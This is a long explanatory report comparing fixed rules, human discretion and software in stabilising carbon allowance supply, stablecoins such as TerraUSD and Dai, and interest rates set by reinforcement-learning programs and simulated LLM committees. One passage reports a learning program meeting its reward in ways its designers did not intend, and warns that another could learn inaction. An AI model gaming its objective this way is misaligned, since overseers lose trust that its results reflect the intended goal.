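The European Union applies a quantity rule to the supply of carbon allowances. Each allowance permits a company to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide, and governments auction many of them. Since 2019, the rule has adjusted these auctions through the Market Stability Reserve, which takes in allowances when too many are in circulation. The thresholds below come from the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026).

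| Allowances in circulation | What happens over the following 12 months |
|---|---|
| Below 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million for auction |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The excess over 833 million goes into the reserve |
| Above 1,096 million | 24% of the total goes into the reserve |

At the end of 2025, 1,023.5 million allowances were in circulation, 190.5 million more than the threshold of 833 million. The reserve will take in that excess from September 2026 to August 2027, and no official has to judge whether the amount is right.

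The formula avoids a jump at 1,096 million allowances, where both methods give about 263 million, but it still has one at the lower threshold. The reserve does nothing when 401 million allowances are in circulation, but releases 100 million when there are 399 million. A company holding a few million allowances could gain by slightly changing the count near that threshold. Negotiators agreed on a more gradual release for the second EU carbon market, which will cover heating and road fuel from 2028, to avoid a similar jump, according to The Brussels Times' *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport*.

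The EU's carbon allowance reserve adjusts supply slowly enough for a committee to approve each change. The Commission counts allowances as of 31 December, publishes the figure around June and spreads the adjustment over the year from September, so the last effects of a surplus at the end of 2025 arrive 20 months later. The case for making the reserve automatic is instead that 27 governments would otherwise argue every year about how scarce allowances should be, and companies deciding whether to build a cleaner steelworks need to know that more than a year ahead.

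The rule also does not depend on the price. If allowances became very expensive in a year when plenty were in circulation, the reserve would still withdraw them. The second carbon market will also have a price trigger. Under a deal the European Parliament approved in September 2026, up to 40 million allowances, double the earlier figure, can enter the market when the price exceeds €45 a tonne in 2020 prices. The Council, which represents the governments, had yet to adopt the deal when The Brussels Times reported the vote in *EU lawmakers split over carbon market reform as allowance rules face overhaul*.

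Politicians have also moved to change the rules of the original reserve, even though it operates automatically. Existing law cancels any allowances the reserve holds above 400 million, and more than 3 billion have been cancelled since 2023. In April 2026, after EU leaders had complained about high and volatile energy prices, the Commission proposed to stop the cancellations and keep the surplus as a buffer. On 20 October, Parliament and the Council agreed instead to raise the limit to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool*. Parliament approved the change on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, but the Council had yet to formally adopt it, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*. A wider proposal would cut the 24% rate to 12% from 2028 and let the thresholds change over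 time from 2029, according to the German research institute Öko-Institut.

Changing the rule took nearly eight months and several public votes, and companies could follow every step. This was political interference, but it was much gentler than the way the SNB changed its rule.

### Rules against discretion

The classic argument for rules is that officials will later want to break their promises. A government may say it won't rescue companies that borrow in dollars without insurance, but when the currency collapses and those companies are about to fail, it will want to rescue them. The companies know this, so they don't insure. A binding rule that fixes the amount of help in advance removes the temptation, and if people believe the rule, they behave differently before any crisis starts. Colombia offers some evidence that belief matters, since the peso moved before the central bank had auctioned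 any options.

Traders who believe that an authority will follow its rule can also exploit it. The Moscow banks did so at small cost to the central bank. In Colombia there is no sign that traders tried to trigger the rule, and its design gave them little reason to. They would have had to move a whole day's average exchange rate just to be able to bid at auction for options priced off the market rate. Speculators do best when the authority offers an unlimited quantity at a fixed price, especially if they suspect that it will give in. Hong Kong has made such an offer for decades and survived, but it has reserves and a tolerance for swings in interest rates that most governments lack.

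The objection that rules can't cope with new kinds of shock is harder to answer. A formula covers the dangers its designers thought of, and Colombia's board and the EU's legislators both faced circumstances in which they no longer wanted to do what their formula required. Lafarguette and Veyrune point out that this prospect weakens a rule even before anyone abandons it, because traders who expect officials to give up will discount the promise from the start. Traders usually have even more reason to doubt discretionary policy, though, because officials who decide case by case haven't made a promise that traders could believe.

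Fixed rules make it possible to find out whether intervention works, an advantage that gets less attention than credibility. Kuersteiner and colleagues could estimate the effect of Colombia's auctions, including the embarrassing result for dollar sales, only because a published threshold separated days that were otherwise alike. Japan spent more than 15 trillion yen in the summer of 2026 at times that its officials chose, so there is no comparable set of days that just missed a trigger from which to estimate what the yen would have done without intervention.

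In all these cases, somebody could still change the rule or switch it off. The board of Colombia's central bank used that power several times with little disruption. The Swiss National Bank used it once and caused a great deal of disruption. Some software-run pegs on blockchains started with nobody who had that power.

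## What happened when software alone defended a currency's price?

Stablecoins are blockchain tokens meant to hold a fixed price, usually one dollar. Brookings puts their total value at about $270 billion in June 2026. The largest ones, such as Tether, are each backed by a company that holds dollars, Treasury bills or similar assets. A few projects instead used code to defend the price without anyone's approval. The code followed fixed rules and involved no AI, so these projects provide little evidence about machine judgement, but they were real tests of stabilisation without human sign-off, with billions of dollars at stake.

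### TerraUSD's promise

Terraform Labs, founded by Do Kwon and Daniel Shin, ran a blockchain called Terra with two main tokens. TerraUSD, or UST, was supposed to be worth $1, while the price of Luna floated. A program on the blockchain exchanged one UST for $1 worth of Luna, and vice versa. It burned (destroyed) the tokens it received and minted (created) the tokens it paid out.

Suppose UST is trading at 98 cents. A trader buys a million UST for $980,000, swaps them for $1 million of new Luna, sells the Luna and keeps $20,000 before fees. The trader's buying pushes the price of UST up, and the swap removes a million UST from circulation. If UST trades above $1, traders profit by doing the reverse.

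The program held no dollars. It paid in new Luna, and the amount depended on Luna's price:

new Luna = dollars redeemed / price of Luna.

The table shows what happens when holders redeem $1 billion of UST while 1 billion Luna already exist. The last column assumes that Luna's total market value stays the same.

| Price of Luna | New Luna created | Luna in existence afterwards | Price afterwards |
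|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 12.5 million | 1.0125 billion | $79.01 |
| $1 | 1 billion | 2 billion | $0.50 |
| $0.10 | 10 billion | 11 billion | $0.009 |

The redemption hardly matters when Luna trades at $80, but at ten cents it cuts the price by about nine-tenths, and the next redemption has to create even more Luna. Anyone who expects this has a reason to sell Luna beforehand.

The most detailed study of the collapse, *Anatomy of a Run* (Liu, Makarov and Schoar, 2023), points out that swaps between UST and Luna need not have moved Luna's price. Rational investors would have treated every UST as a claim on Luna from the start, much as shareholders allow for debt that lenders can convert into shares, so Luna would have been cheaper all along. But social media discussions suggest that many people valued Luna as if UST did not exist. When Luna's total value fell to that of UST, they took this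 as a sign that Luna could no longer support UST.

A safeguard against price manipulation also weakened the defence. The program took Luna's price from outside exchanges every 30 seconds, so someone could have pushed the price down there, swapped UST for a large amount of cheap Luna and then pushed the price back up. To prevent this, the program charged fees that rose with the volume of swaps. But a trader who pays a 10% fee gains nothing from a 10% discount on UST. During the run, the fees rose almost in step with the discount, and most large depositors sold their UST on exchanges instead of swapping it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of stablecoin designs, cites Kurovskiy and colleagues, who also blame the changing fees, along with poor liquidity.

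### A misleading track record

People held UST mainly for the interest. A lending program called Anchor paid depositors about 19.5% a year, while similar programs paid 2–3% on other stablecoins. Borrowers' payments did not cover this interest, and by April 2022 the subsidy needed to make up the difference had reached $6 million a day. The supply of UST grew to 18.5 billion, with about 12 billion deposited in Anchor.

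People could vote to change Anchor's rate, but the voters held Anchor's own token and earned more when deposits grew. Liu and colleagues argue that these voters did not bear the full risk their decisions created for Luna's holders. In March 2022 they agreed to let the rate fall from 1 May by at most 1.5 percentage points a month, which was far too slow to matter.

UST had already failed once, in May 2021, when it fell below 92 cents. It recovered with the help of a trading firm that bought millions of dollars of UST under an agreement with Kwon, according to *Crypto-Enabled Fraudster Sentenced For Orchestrating $40 Billion Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Liu and colleagues add that Terraform made nearly all the swaps of UST for Luna during the episode. Kwon nevertheless claimed that the program had restored the price on its own, so investors who judged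 the software by this recovery were unknowingly judging a rescue by people. By May 2022 the UST market was about nine times larger, and a similar rescue would have cost far more.

### May 2022, day by day

By then Terra also had a reserve that people could spend at their discretion. In January 2022 Kwon had announced the Luna Foundation Guard, which was to hold the reserve, and by 6 May the Guard owned about 80,300 bitcoin. The table takes the course of the run from Liu and colleagues, the reserve's trades from Levin's *Luna Foundation Guard Spent $3B In Unsuccessful Bid To Defend UST Peg*, and the dates of Luna's 99% fall and the final halt from *Investigating shocking events in the Ethereum stablecoin ecosystem* (2024).

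| May 2022 | UST and Luna | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | Two large holders withdraw about 375 million UST from Anchor; late in the evening the price slips to 97.5 cents | Terraform's trading programs buy UST and bring it back to 99.5 cents |
| 8 May | Withdrawals continue, with UST still close to $1 | The reserve gives up nearly 47,000 bitcoin and about $50 million of other stablecoins for 1.57 billion UST |
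| 9–10 May | Luna's total value falls to that of UST; UST drops to 75 cents, then recovers to about 90 | Terraform sells 33,206 of the reserve's bitcoin for 1.16 billion UST |
| 11–12 May | The supply of Luna, still below 1 billion on 11 May, grows explosively; by 12 May its price is down almost 99% | The reserve swaps 884 million UST for 221 million Luna to protect its voting power |
| 13 May | 5.89 trillion Luna exist; UST is below 20 cents | Terra halts its blockchain and the swaps stop |

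The trade on 12 May was necessary because each Luna carried one vote on Terra's rules. As the program created trillions of new Luna, outsiders could have bought control of the network for very little, including the power to repair the program.

Over the week, holders swapped 7.42 billion UST, about 40% of the supply. Terra's public ledger let large investors watch each other leave, which sped up the run. Danielsson and Uthemann worried about this kind of common signal, but here it came from the investors' own withdrawals. Uhlig (2022), in *A Luna-tic Stablecoin Crash*, infers from a model that most UST holders waited to burn their tokens until the swap seemed likely to be suspended.

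All depositors could see the same data, but the larger ones used it better. Liu and colleagues found that addresses with more than 10 million UST in Anchor lost 26% on average, while those with less than 1,000 UST lost 76%. The smallest depositors kept adding money until 10 May. The collapse wiped out about $50 billion of market value, and prosecutors put investors' losses at more than $40 billion.

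Human discretion did not save UST either. An audit by the consultancy JS Held, reported in CoinDesk's *Luna Foundation Guard Spent $2.8B Defending UST Peg, Third-Party Audit Finds* (2022), found that the reserve spent $2.8 billion defending the peg and Terraform spent another $613 million. On 16 May the reserve had 313 bitcoin left, according to Locke (2022). Traders knew that it had never held more than about a sixth of what it needed to buy back all the UST.

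The reserve's spending also drew criticism. Its largest trade, on 8 May, was with a counterparty it did not name, and Levin quotes a critic who called it "shocking" that insiders could cash out at close to full price. The U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, says Kwon secretly controlled the supposedly independent reserve and misappropriated hundreds of millions of dollars from it. He pleaded guilty to fraud charges in August 2025 and received a 15-year prison sentence. The reserve is therefore a poor test of whether honest officials with enough money could have stopped the run, although it shows how little protection a nominal human overseer may give.

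### MakerDAO on 12 March 2020

Dai, another token meant to be worth a dollar, had much better backing but still ran into trouble. It came from MakerDAO, an organisation whose rules are set by holders of its MKR token, who vote on them. Borrowers created Dai by locking up ether, the Ethereum blockchain's currency, worth at least 150% of what they borrowed. If the ether's value fell below that, MakerDAO's software seized it and auctioned it for Dai.

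Suppose a borrower locks up 100 ether at $194 each and takes out 10,000 Dai. If the price of ether falls below $150, the software seizes the ether and auctions it. At $130, the ether is worth $13,000, so the auction should raise the 10,000 Dai owed and a 13% penalty, leaving the borrower with ether worth $1,700.

On 12 March 2020, during the first market panic over the coronavirus, ether fell from $194 to $111. So many people tried to move tokens that the average Ethereum fee rose more than sixfold, and many transactions were delayed or failed. According to Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*, MakerDAO's price feed still showed $166 when the real price was about $130. The feed had a built-in delay of one hour, as *SigVM* (2021) explains, and relied on outside servers to deliver new prices.

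The delay gave some borrowers time to add ether. But when the update arrived, the reported price dropped by more than 20% in one step. In the example, the value of the ether backing the loan fell from 166% of the debt to 130%. A borrower whose program was set to add ether at 155% got no warning, because the feed never reported a price at which the program would act.

The software then started 4,447 auctions for about 1,200 loans. The bidders were also programs, known as keepers, run by only about four operators. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) reports that one operator had technical trouble, one ran out of Dai, and the other two bid practically nothing. These were ascending auctions, in which the highest bid wins however low it is, so the winners took more than $8 million of ether and paid only transaction fees. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (2021)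 estimates liquidators' total profit from MakerDAO that month at $13.13 million. MakerDAO found too little evidence to decide whether the zero bids were a deliberate attack.

The auctions left about 5.4 million Dai unbacked. The ether sold for nothing was worth more than this, so ordinary bids would have covered most or all of the gap. Those bids might have been below the full market price, though, because Dai had become scarce. Borrowers needed it to repay their loans, and their buying drove its price as high as $1.126. *While Stability Lasts* (2020) compares this to a short squeeze, in which people who have to buy push up the price they pay.

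MKR holders rejected a complete shutdown and voted for repairs:

- They raised the maximum auction lot from 50 to 500 ether, so that keepers had fewer auctions to follow, and gave them more time to bid.
- They adjusted other settings to bring Dai back down to $1.
- They accepted USDC, a stablecoin backed by dollars, as collateral that would not fall with ether.

The software covered the shortfall by creating new MKR and selling it. By 29 March it had sold 20,980 MKR for 5.3 million Dai, at the expense of existing holders. This resembles what Terra did with Luna, but the sum was about five million dollars instead of several billion, and buyers still wanted MKR.

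MakerDAO later replaced the auction design. *StableSims* (2022) describes the new version, in which the price starts high and falls until someone accepts it. If the price falls too far, a keeper has to restart the auction before anyone can buy, so a lone bidder can no longer win by offering zero. The auction still depends on a working price feed, because the opening price comes from it.

Dai also became less independent as it came to rely on companies' promises to pay dollars, in the form of stablecoins backed by conventional assets. Liu and colleagues note that Dai often strayed from $1 until it began relying on these coins.

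### RAI and its moving target

RAI, a token from the Reflexer project, also used ether as collateral but was not pegged to one dollar. Its software set a target price, called the redemption price, and adjusted it according to demand. If RAI traded above the target, the software began to lower the target. This made RAI less attractive to hold and cheaper to borrow, so borrowers had a reason to create more and sell it.

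Engineers use similar feedback rules to control temperature or speed. A proportional-integral controller, applied to RAI, would set

daily change in target = Kₚ × eₜ + Kᵢ × (e₁ + … + eₜ),

where e is the target minus the market price. The proportional term, with strength Kₚ, responds to today's gap. The integral term, with strength Kᵢ, responds to the sum of all the gaps so far.

Suppose the target is $3.00, RAI has traded at $3.06 for ten days, Kₚ is 0.01 and Kᵢ is 0.001. Today's gap is −$0.06, so the proportional term lowers the target by $0.0006 a day, or about 7% a year. If we ignore the small changes in the target, the gaps add up to −$0.60, so the integral term lowers it by another $0.0006.

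The integral term matters when a gap persists. Suppose people like RAI enough to hold it while its target falls by 7% a year. A purely proportional rule would leave the price six cents above the target indefinitely, because a smaller gap would make the target fall more slowly. The integral term keeps growing until the gap closes. It can also overshoot, because the accumulated sum keeps pushing after the price has returned to its target.

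Reflexer's controller used only the proportional term, according to *Improving DeFi Mechanisms with Dynamic Games and Optimal Control* (2024), which proposes a different kind of controller. It therefore responded in proportion to each gap between RAI's market price and its target, but had no way of correcting a gap that lasted. A search of published sources found no measurement of how closely the price followed the target. RAI is evidence that software can set a rate continuously without a committee, but not that the rate kept the price steady. Its design did avoid Terra's central weakness, because it had no promised one-dollar price for speculators to attack.

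### Closing winning bets on 10 October 2025

The largest recent test involved automatic trades meant to keep exchanges solvent. On 10 October 2025, as cryptocurrency prices fell sharply, exchanges closed many profitable positions in perpetual futures without asking their owners. Perpetual futures are bets on a coin's price that have no expiry date and require only a small deposit.

In a simplified example, one trader bets that a coin's price will rise and another bets that it will fall. Each bet covers 100 coins at $100, and the first trader has deposited $1,000. A fall to $90 would wipe out the deposit, so the exchange tries to sell the losing position before the price gets that low. But if buyers disappear and the price reaches $88, the loss is $1,200, and no one is there to pay the $200 beyond the deposit.

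Automatic deleveraging takes the shortfall out of the winning trader's profit. The exchange closes both positions at $90 instead of $88, so the second trader receives $1,000 instead of $1,200 and misses any further gain. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) describes this as a last resort that follows a published rule and can't be undone. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) cites reports of its broad use on 10 and 11 October, including at two major exchanges, Hyperliquid and Binance.

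According to *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026), Hyperliquid's software closed positions with a face value of $2.047 billion that day, mostly between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC. Face value is the value of the coins those positions covered, which is much larger than the profit traders gave up. No one could have consulted the owners in five minutes, but they had accepted the rule when they chose to trade on Hyperliquid.

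The effect of the closures on prices is uncertain. Closing two opposite bets against each other sends no sell order to the market, so it can relieve pressure when buyers are scarce. But the winner in the example may have owned 100 coins and placed the bet as insurance against a fall. Without that insurance, the winner has an obvious reason to sell the coins. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* charts prices during the day, but a chart can't separate the effect of the closures from the fall that caused them. The October figures provide evidence only about keeping an exchange solvent, which is a different goal from steadying a price.

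### Bad automation or too little backing?

TerraUSD (UST) lost its dollar peg because no solid assets backed it, although its software broadly worked as designed. A person approving each swap could only have paid out more Luna or refused, and refusing would have ended the peg that day. A cap on new Luna would have protected Luna holders but hurt UST holders. With a reserve of 18.5 billion actual dollars, the same program could have paid every UST holder without human approval.

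MakerDAO, by contrast, had enough ether, but it used old prices and sold to almost anyone who bid. A person would have rejected a bid of zero, but so would one line of code requiring bids of at least half the last reported price. With thousands of auctions in progress, the code would have been more reliable than a person, provided it had a recent price.

The October closures began when losses in individual accounts exceeded deposits. The automatic rule determined who would bear those losses. A person approving the closures might have chosen more fairly which winning accounts to charge, but that approval couldn't have supplied the missing money.

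### What stablecoin law now requires

European and American law now focuses on what backs a stablecoin. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation covers stablecoins regardless of how they hold their value. Its preamble, quoted by the law firm A&O Shearman, includes "so-called algorithmic 'stablecoins'", whose software changes their supply in response to demand. Under the regulation, a stablecoin that tracks a single official currency, as UST did, is an e-money token. Only a bank or an authorised e-money institution may issue one, and holders can redeem it at face value. All other stablecoins are asset-referenced tokens, and the European Union's *Article 36 Obligation to have a reserve of assets* (2023) requires their issuers to hold a reserve at all times.

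A token supported only by newly created sister tokens would have great difficulty meeting either set of requirements. But the rules apply to issuers, meaning people, companies or other undertakings, so they are harder to enforce against a protocol with no identifiable issuer.

The United States passed its stablecoin law, the GENIUS Act, in July 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stablecoin Legislation* (2026), the act covers tokens issued for payment or settlement that holders can redeem for a fixed amount, and generally requires American issuers to obtain state or federal approval. Issuers must back every token at least one-for-one with eligible assets such as Treasury bills, according to Brookings. Luna would not have qualified as backing, so an approved issuer couldn't offer a copy of UST as a payment stablecoin. That doesn't settle how the law would treat such a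 token sold for another purpose. The act takes effect on 18 January 2027, or 120 days after regulators issue the final rules if that is earlier, according to Chapman's *GENIUS Act Rulemaking and Reporting Tracker* (2026).

These reserve requirements address the failure that destroyed UST, but they would not stop a program from acting on an hour-old price or accepting a bid of zero.

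## Could a learning system set interest rates or intervene better than a rule or a committee?

A learning system would work out its own response, unlike Colombia's 4% trigger and TerraUSD's swap formula, which people wrote. Economists have tried this on interest rates, which a central bank raises to slow spending and inflation and cuts to support output and jobs. The best learned policies do well in simulation, but that is much weaker evidence of how they would do in a real economy, where people react to what the central bank does, and weaker still of how they would do at currency intervention.

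### The formula to beat

In 1993 the economist John Taylor showed that a short formula described American interest-rate decisions quite well:

i = r* + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y.

Here i is the interest rate, π is inflation and π* is the central bank's inflation target. The output gap, y, is the percentage by which the economy's production exceeds the level it can sustain, so it is negative in a slump. The neutral real rate, r*, is the interest rate minus inflation that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy.

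Suppose r* is 2%, inflation is 3%, the target is 2% and output is 1% above its sustainable level. Then

i = 2 + 3 + 0.5 × (3 − 2) + 0.5 × 1 = 6%.

If inflation rose to 4%, the formula would give an interest rate of 7.5%. The rate rises by more than inflation does, so borrowing becomes more expensive in real terms, which restrains prices.

Anyone can check the arithmetic, but the inputs are less certain, because nobody can observe r* and statisticians revise their estimates of output. If r* were 1%, the answer above would be 5%. *Teaching an Artificial Central Bank to Conduct Monetary Policy* (Flak, 2025) reports that Federal Reserve officials commonly consult rules like this one but still rely on judgement. It quotes Jerome Powell, later the Federal Reserve's chair, who said in 2017 that he could think of no critical, complex human activity that could be safely reduced to a simple equation.

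### Trial and error in a model economy

Reinforcement learning replaces the formula with a program that learns by trial and error, as the Q-learning investors in the fund-redemption game did. For a central bank, the state is what the program observes each quarter, such as inflation and the output gap, and the action is the interest rate it sets. The reward is the score that the program receives for each action. Hinterlang and Tänzer (2021), in *Optimal monetary policy using reinforcement learning*, use

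reward = −0.5(π − 2)² − 0.5y²,

where π and y are the values in the following quarter. Inflation of 3% with an output gap of 1% scores −1, while inflation of 4% with the same gap scores −2.5. Because the formula squares each miss, one large miss costs more than several small ones. Misses of more than two percentage points also bring a heavy extra penalty.

No country would let a program train on its real economy, so it trains in a model instead. Hinterlang and Tänzer fitted two equations to American data from mid-1987 to mid-2007. One predicts inflation and the other the output gap, using recent values of both and past interest rates.

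A training episode starts from some state of the economy. The program picks an interest rate, with a little randomness so that it tries different rates, and the model calculates the next quarter, adding random shocks. A second network, called the critic, estimates the total reward likely to follow from that choice, and the program shifts towards rates with higher estimates. The episode ends when inflation and output are both close to target, or after 50 quarters. One training run has 500 episodes. The program receives only the numbers the two equations produce, not the equations themselves.

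### Better than Taylor, inside the model

Hinterlang and Tänzer built two models of the economy. One uses linear equations, so a one-point rise in the interest rate always has the same effect. The other uses neural networks, which can represent effects that vary with economic conditions.

In the linear economy, the best learned rule had an average loss (the reward with its sign reversed) of 1.80, compared with 1.91 for the interest rates the Federal Reserve actually set and 1.96 for the Taylor rule. The learned rule's loss was about 6% lower than the Federal Reserve's. In the neural-network economy, learned rules that kept the form of a simple formula cut the loss by over 35%, and learned policies that were themselves neural networks cut it by over 43%.

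The simple learned rules use the same inputs as Taylor's, with different numbers. The last column applies each rule to the example above.

| Rule | Constant | Multiplier on inflation | Multiplier on output gap | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6.0% |
| Learned in the linear economy | 1.14 | 2.54 | 0.42 | 9.2% |
| Learned in the neural-network economy | 0.86 | 1.35 | 0.78 | 5.7% |

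The two learned rules come from the same algorithm, the same reward and the same 20 years of data, yet the interest rates they set are 3.5 percentage points apart. The choice of model affected the rate far more here than the choice between Taylor's numbers and learned ones.

The neural-network economy fits the data better, with about 25% less squared error, but oddly, a higher interest rate raises inflation in it when output is below its sustainable level. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest this may come from the 1990s, when the American economy recovered while inflation fell, partly because computers were getting cheaper. In their simulation, the Taylor rule kept rates relatively high in a slump, which pushed inflation up and output further down. Part of the 35% or 43% may therefore come from avoiding an effect that appears only because of the period sampled.

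Flak first tested learning on a simplified economy whose best policy is known from mathematics. The typical miss on inflation was 2.47 percentage points under the best policy, 2.48 under the learned one and 2.54 under a Taylor rule. The program came close to the best policy without being told how the economy worked, but even the best policy was only slightly better than the Taylor rule. In a fuller simulation, interest rates could not go below zero and people began to expect high inflation once inflation had exceeded the target. The learned policy cut losses there by 10–50% compared with Taylor rules, depending on the settings. It also tracked the Federal Reserve's past decisions more closely than Taylor's original formula did, with a correlation of 0.87 against 0.77. Flak describes the work as a preliminary draft.

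*Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty* (Wang, Feinstein and Chen, 2025) reports weaker results. It tests a range of learning methods in a linear model of the economy fitted to American data from 1955 to 2025. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple Q-learning | −615 | 310 |
| Deep Q-network, a neural-network version | −681 | 438 |
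| Taylor rule | −683 | 502 |
| Never changing the interest rate | −715 | 409 |
| SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning | −786 | 447 |

Simple Q-learning came first, but scores varied so much between runs that its lead over the Taylor rule means little. If the scores followed bell curves, a random Q-learning run would beat a random Taylor rule run only about 55% of the time. The narrower spread may be worth more than the better average, since central banks care a great deal about avoiding the worst outcomes. At the other end of the ranking, SARSA did worse than leaving the interest rate alone for up to 20 years.

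Wang and colleagues also note that they trained and tested every program in the same fitted model. The ranking shows which method best solved that model, but it gives little evidence of how well any of them would perform if the economy changed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that such algorithms are sensitive to small choices in their set-up and can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong. Rawat finds that older mathematical methods generally match or beat reinforcement learning when they can compute the answer exactly.

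### A committee of language models

Central banks usually set rates by committee, and LLMs can imitate a committee's discussion. The Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee has 12 voting members and meets eight times a year. In *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*, Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa (2025) simulated this committee with seven copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They instructed two copies to be hawkish (keen to raise rates to fight inflation) and two to be dovish (keen to support the economy). The other three were neutral.

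Each copy received the Federal Reserve's summary of regional business conditions, recent inflation and unemployment figures, and the last two rate decisions. It then predicted whether the real committee would raise, hold or cut the rate two weeks later. The copies saw each other's answers and reasons and could revise their own for up to ten rounds. If they still disagreed, the most common answer became the group's prediction.

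The test covered 60 meetings between 2000 and 2025, of which 15 ended in a rise, 30 in a hold and 15 in a cut. The simulated committee was right 31 times, one more than if it had always answered "hold". That comparison is a little harsh on the committee, because always answering "hold" would have missed every change. On the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives rises, holds and cuts equal weight, the committee reached 0.48, while constant holding would get 0.22. The committee never predicted a rise when the real decision was a cut, or the reverse, but it correctly predicted only four of the 15 cuts.

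Debate raised the F1 score from 0.42 to 0.48, but it also made the copies more likely to vote to hold rates. Votes to hold rose from 234 of 420 to 296, while votes for a cut fell from 51 to 28. A real committee whose debates reduced support for cuts in this way would respond late to recessions.

A newer and larger model might do much better. But GPT-4o-mini's training data probably included accounts of most of these meetings, so even this modest score may overstate its forecasting ability. Takano and colleagues asked the models to predict what the Federal Reserve would do. A model with a perfect score would have predicted every mistake the Federal Reserve made, so the score would not show that the model could set better rates.

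### When people respond to the policy

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data depend on the policy in force at the time, so they can break down when the policy changes. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, is the most serious objection to training an automated central bank in a model fitted to historical data.

Suppose each year's inflation is

inflation = expected inflation + 0.25 × output gap.

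After a long calm period, people expect 2% inflation. A program trained on those years estimates that keeping output 2% above its sustainable level would raise inflation only to 2.5%, which looks like a good trade-off. But if people start to expect whatever inflation was last year, wages and prices follow, and inflation rises by another half point every year, reaching 7% after ten years. The program could not have learned this from the calm years, because nobody had tried the policy then.

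Human committees also use models fitted to the past, so the critique applies to them too. A learning system is more exposed, though, because it searches for whatever scores well in the model, including policies that score well only because the model is wrong. A committee member would at least question a model in which higher interest rates cause inflation in a slump.

Hinterlang and Tänzer reply that people would have had little reason to behave differently, because their rules only alter policy within a period when the Federal Reserve was already aiming for low, stable inflation. This is reasonable for small adjustments but less convincing for a rule that sets interest rates at 9.2% where Taylor's rule would set 6%.

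They also tested their simple learned rules in 11 other economic models, which can represent people who look ahead and adjust to policy. The learned rules generally kept those economies more stable than the common formulas did. This is the best answer to Lucas's critique in any of these experiments, but it doesn't cover the neural-network policies with the largest gains.

Another reply is to let the simulated public learn as well. *Deep reinforcement learning in a monetary model* (Chen, Cont and colleagues, 2025), a Bank of England staff paper, uses the same kind of learning to represent people who are not perfectly rational. If a central bank program trained among such households, they would change their behaviour when it changed policy. Flak, who sets the Lucas critique aside for now, expects progress here because reinforcement learning has mastered games such as chess and Dota 2 against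 opponents who adapt. Chess has fixed rules, however, and a program can play millions of games under the same conditions it will face later. An economist has to guess how households learn, and any error in that guess would carry over into the policy the program learns.

### What the reward leaves out

The designers of a reward function have to decide how to weigh every trade-off before training starts. The table compares two outcomes. In the first, inflation is on target at 2% but output is 2% below its sustainable level. In the second, output is at its sustainable level but inflation is 4%. The penalties use each experiment's own weights, scaled so that inflation has a weight of one, and leave out any penalty for changing interest rates. Wang and colleagues penalise unemployment instead of the output gap, so their row uses the rule of thumb that an extra percentage point of unemployment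 goes with 2% less output.

| Experiment | Weight on output gap | Penalty for the slump | Penalty for the inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 0.125 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Hinterlang and Tänzer | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Flak | 4 | 16 | 4 |

The first program would allow the slump, the third would allow the inflation, and the second would score the two outcomes equally. None of these weights is an error. Flak chose them so that each goal would account for about a third of the Taylor rule's losses, which is a sensible way to set up an experiment but doesn't show how much unemployment a country should tolerate. Writing the weights down lets a board or a parliament debate them, whereas members of a human committee can vote for years without revealing theirs.

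Omissions from a reward are harder to notice. Hinterlang and Tänzer's reward has no term for sudden changes in interest rates, which can ruin borrowers, and none of the three rewards has a term for bank failures. Programs also meet their targets in ways their designers didn't intend. In Flak's early runs, the artificial central bank kept inflation too high to guard against a spiral of falling prices that it couldn't fight once interest rates had reached zero. Flak considered this unrealistic and changed the simulated economy. Yet some economists have proposed a higher inflation target for much the same reason, so someone had to decide whether the program's behaviour reflected a flaw in the simulation or a good policy.

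The length of time the reward covers also matters. Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026), in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*, are building a system in which an LLM sets policy in six simulated economies. They have not yet reported results for the trained model, but they tested the reward on policy moves chosen by hand. In a simulated recession, a small rate cut raised the measured loss from 216 to 219, and a cut ten times as large raised it to 248. Cutting rates in a recession is standard policy, but it scored badly because the test covered a short period and the benefits of a cut can take several quarters to arrive. Dubey and colleagues warn that a program trained on such scores could learn that doing nothing is safest. A longer period would help, but the program would then have to work out which of many earlier decisions caused a good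 result.

The authorities may not know in advance what they will want in a financial crisis. *AI and financial stability* (Danielsson, 2025) contrasts the rules for individual banks, which are written down and change slowly, with the goals for the whole system, which are vague and shift as a crisis gets worse. Officials may decide only at the last moment whether to save a failing bank or let it fail, so nobody could have put that choice into a reward function a year earlier.

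### Too few crises to learn from

Danielsson estimates that financial crises occur about once every 43 years. At that rate, a 20-year sample has only about a 37% chance of containing one. Hinterlang and Tänzer ended their sample before the 2008 crisis because the Federal Reserve then began buying bonds on a large scale, and the only policy tool in their model is an interest rate.

When output is well above its sustainable level and inflation is above target, one of Hinterlang and Tänzer's neural-network policies sets a lower interest rate than it would if output were normal. Almost any economist would set a higher one. Hinterlang and Tänzer suggest that this combination may never have come up in training, since inflation in their data peaked at 4.2% and the output gap at 2.4%. The policy still produces an interest rate for these conditions, with no warning that it may be unreliable.

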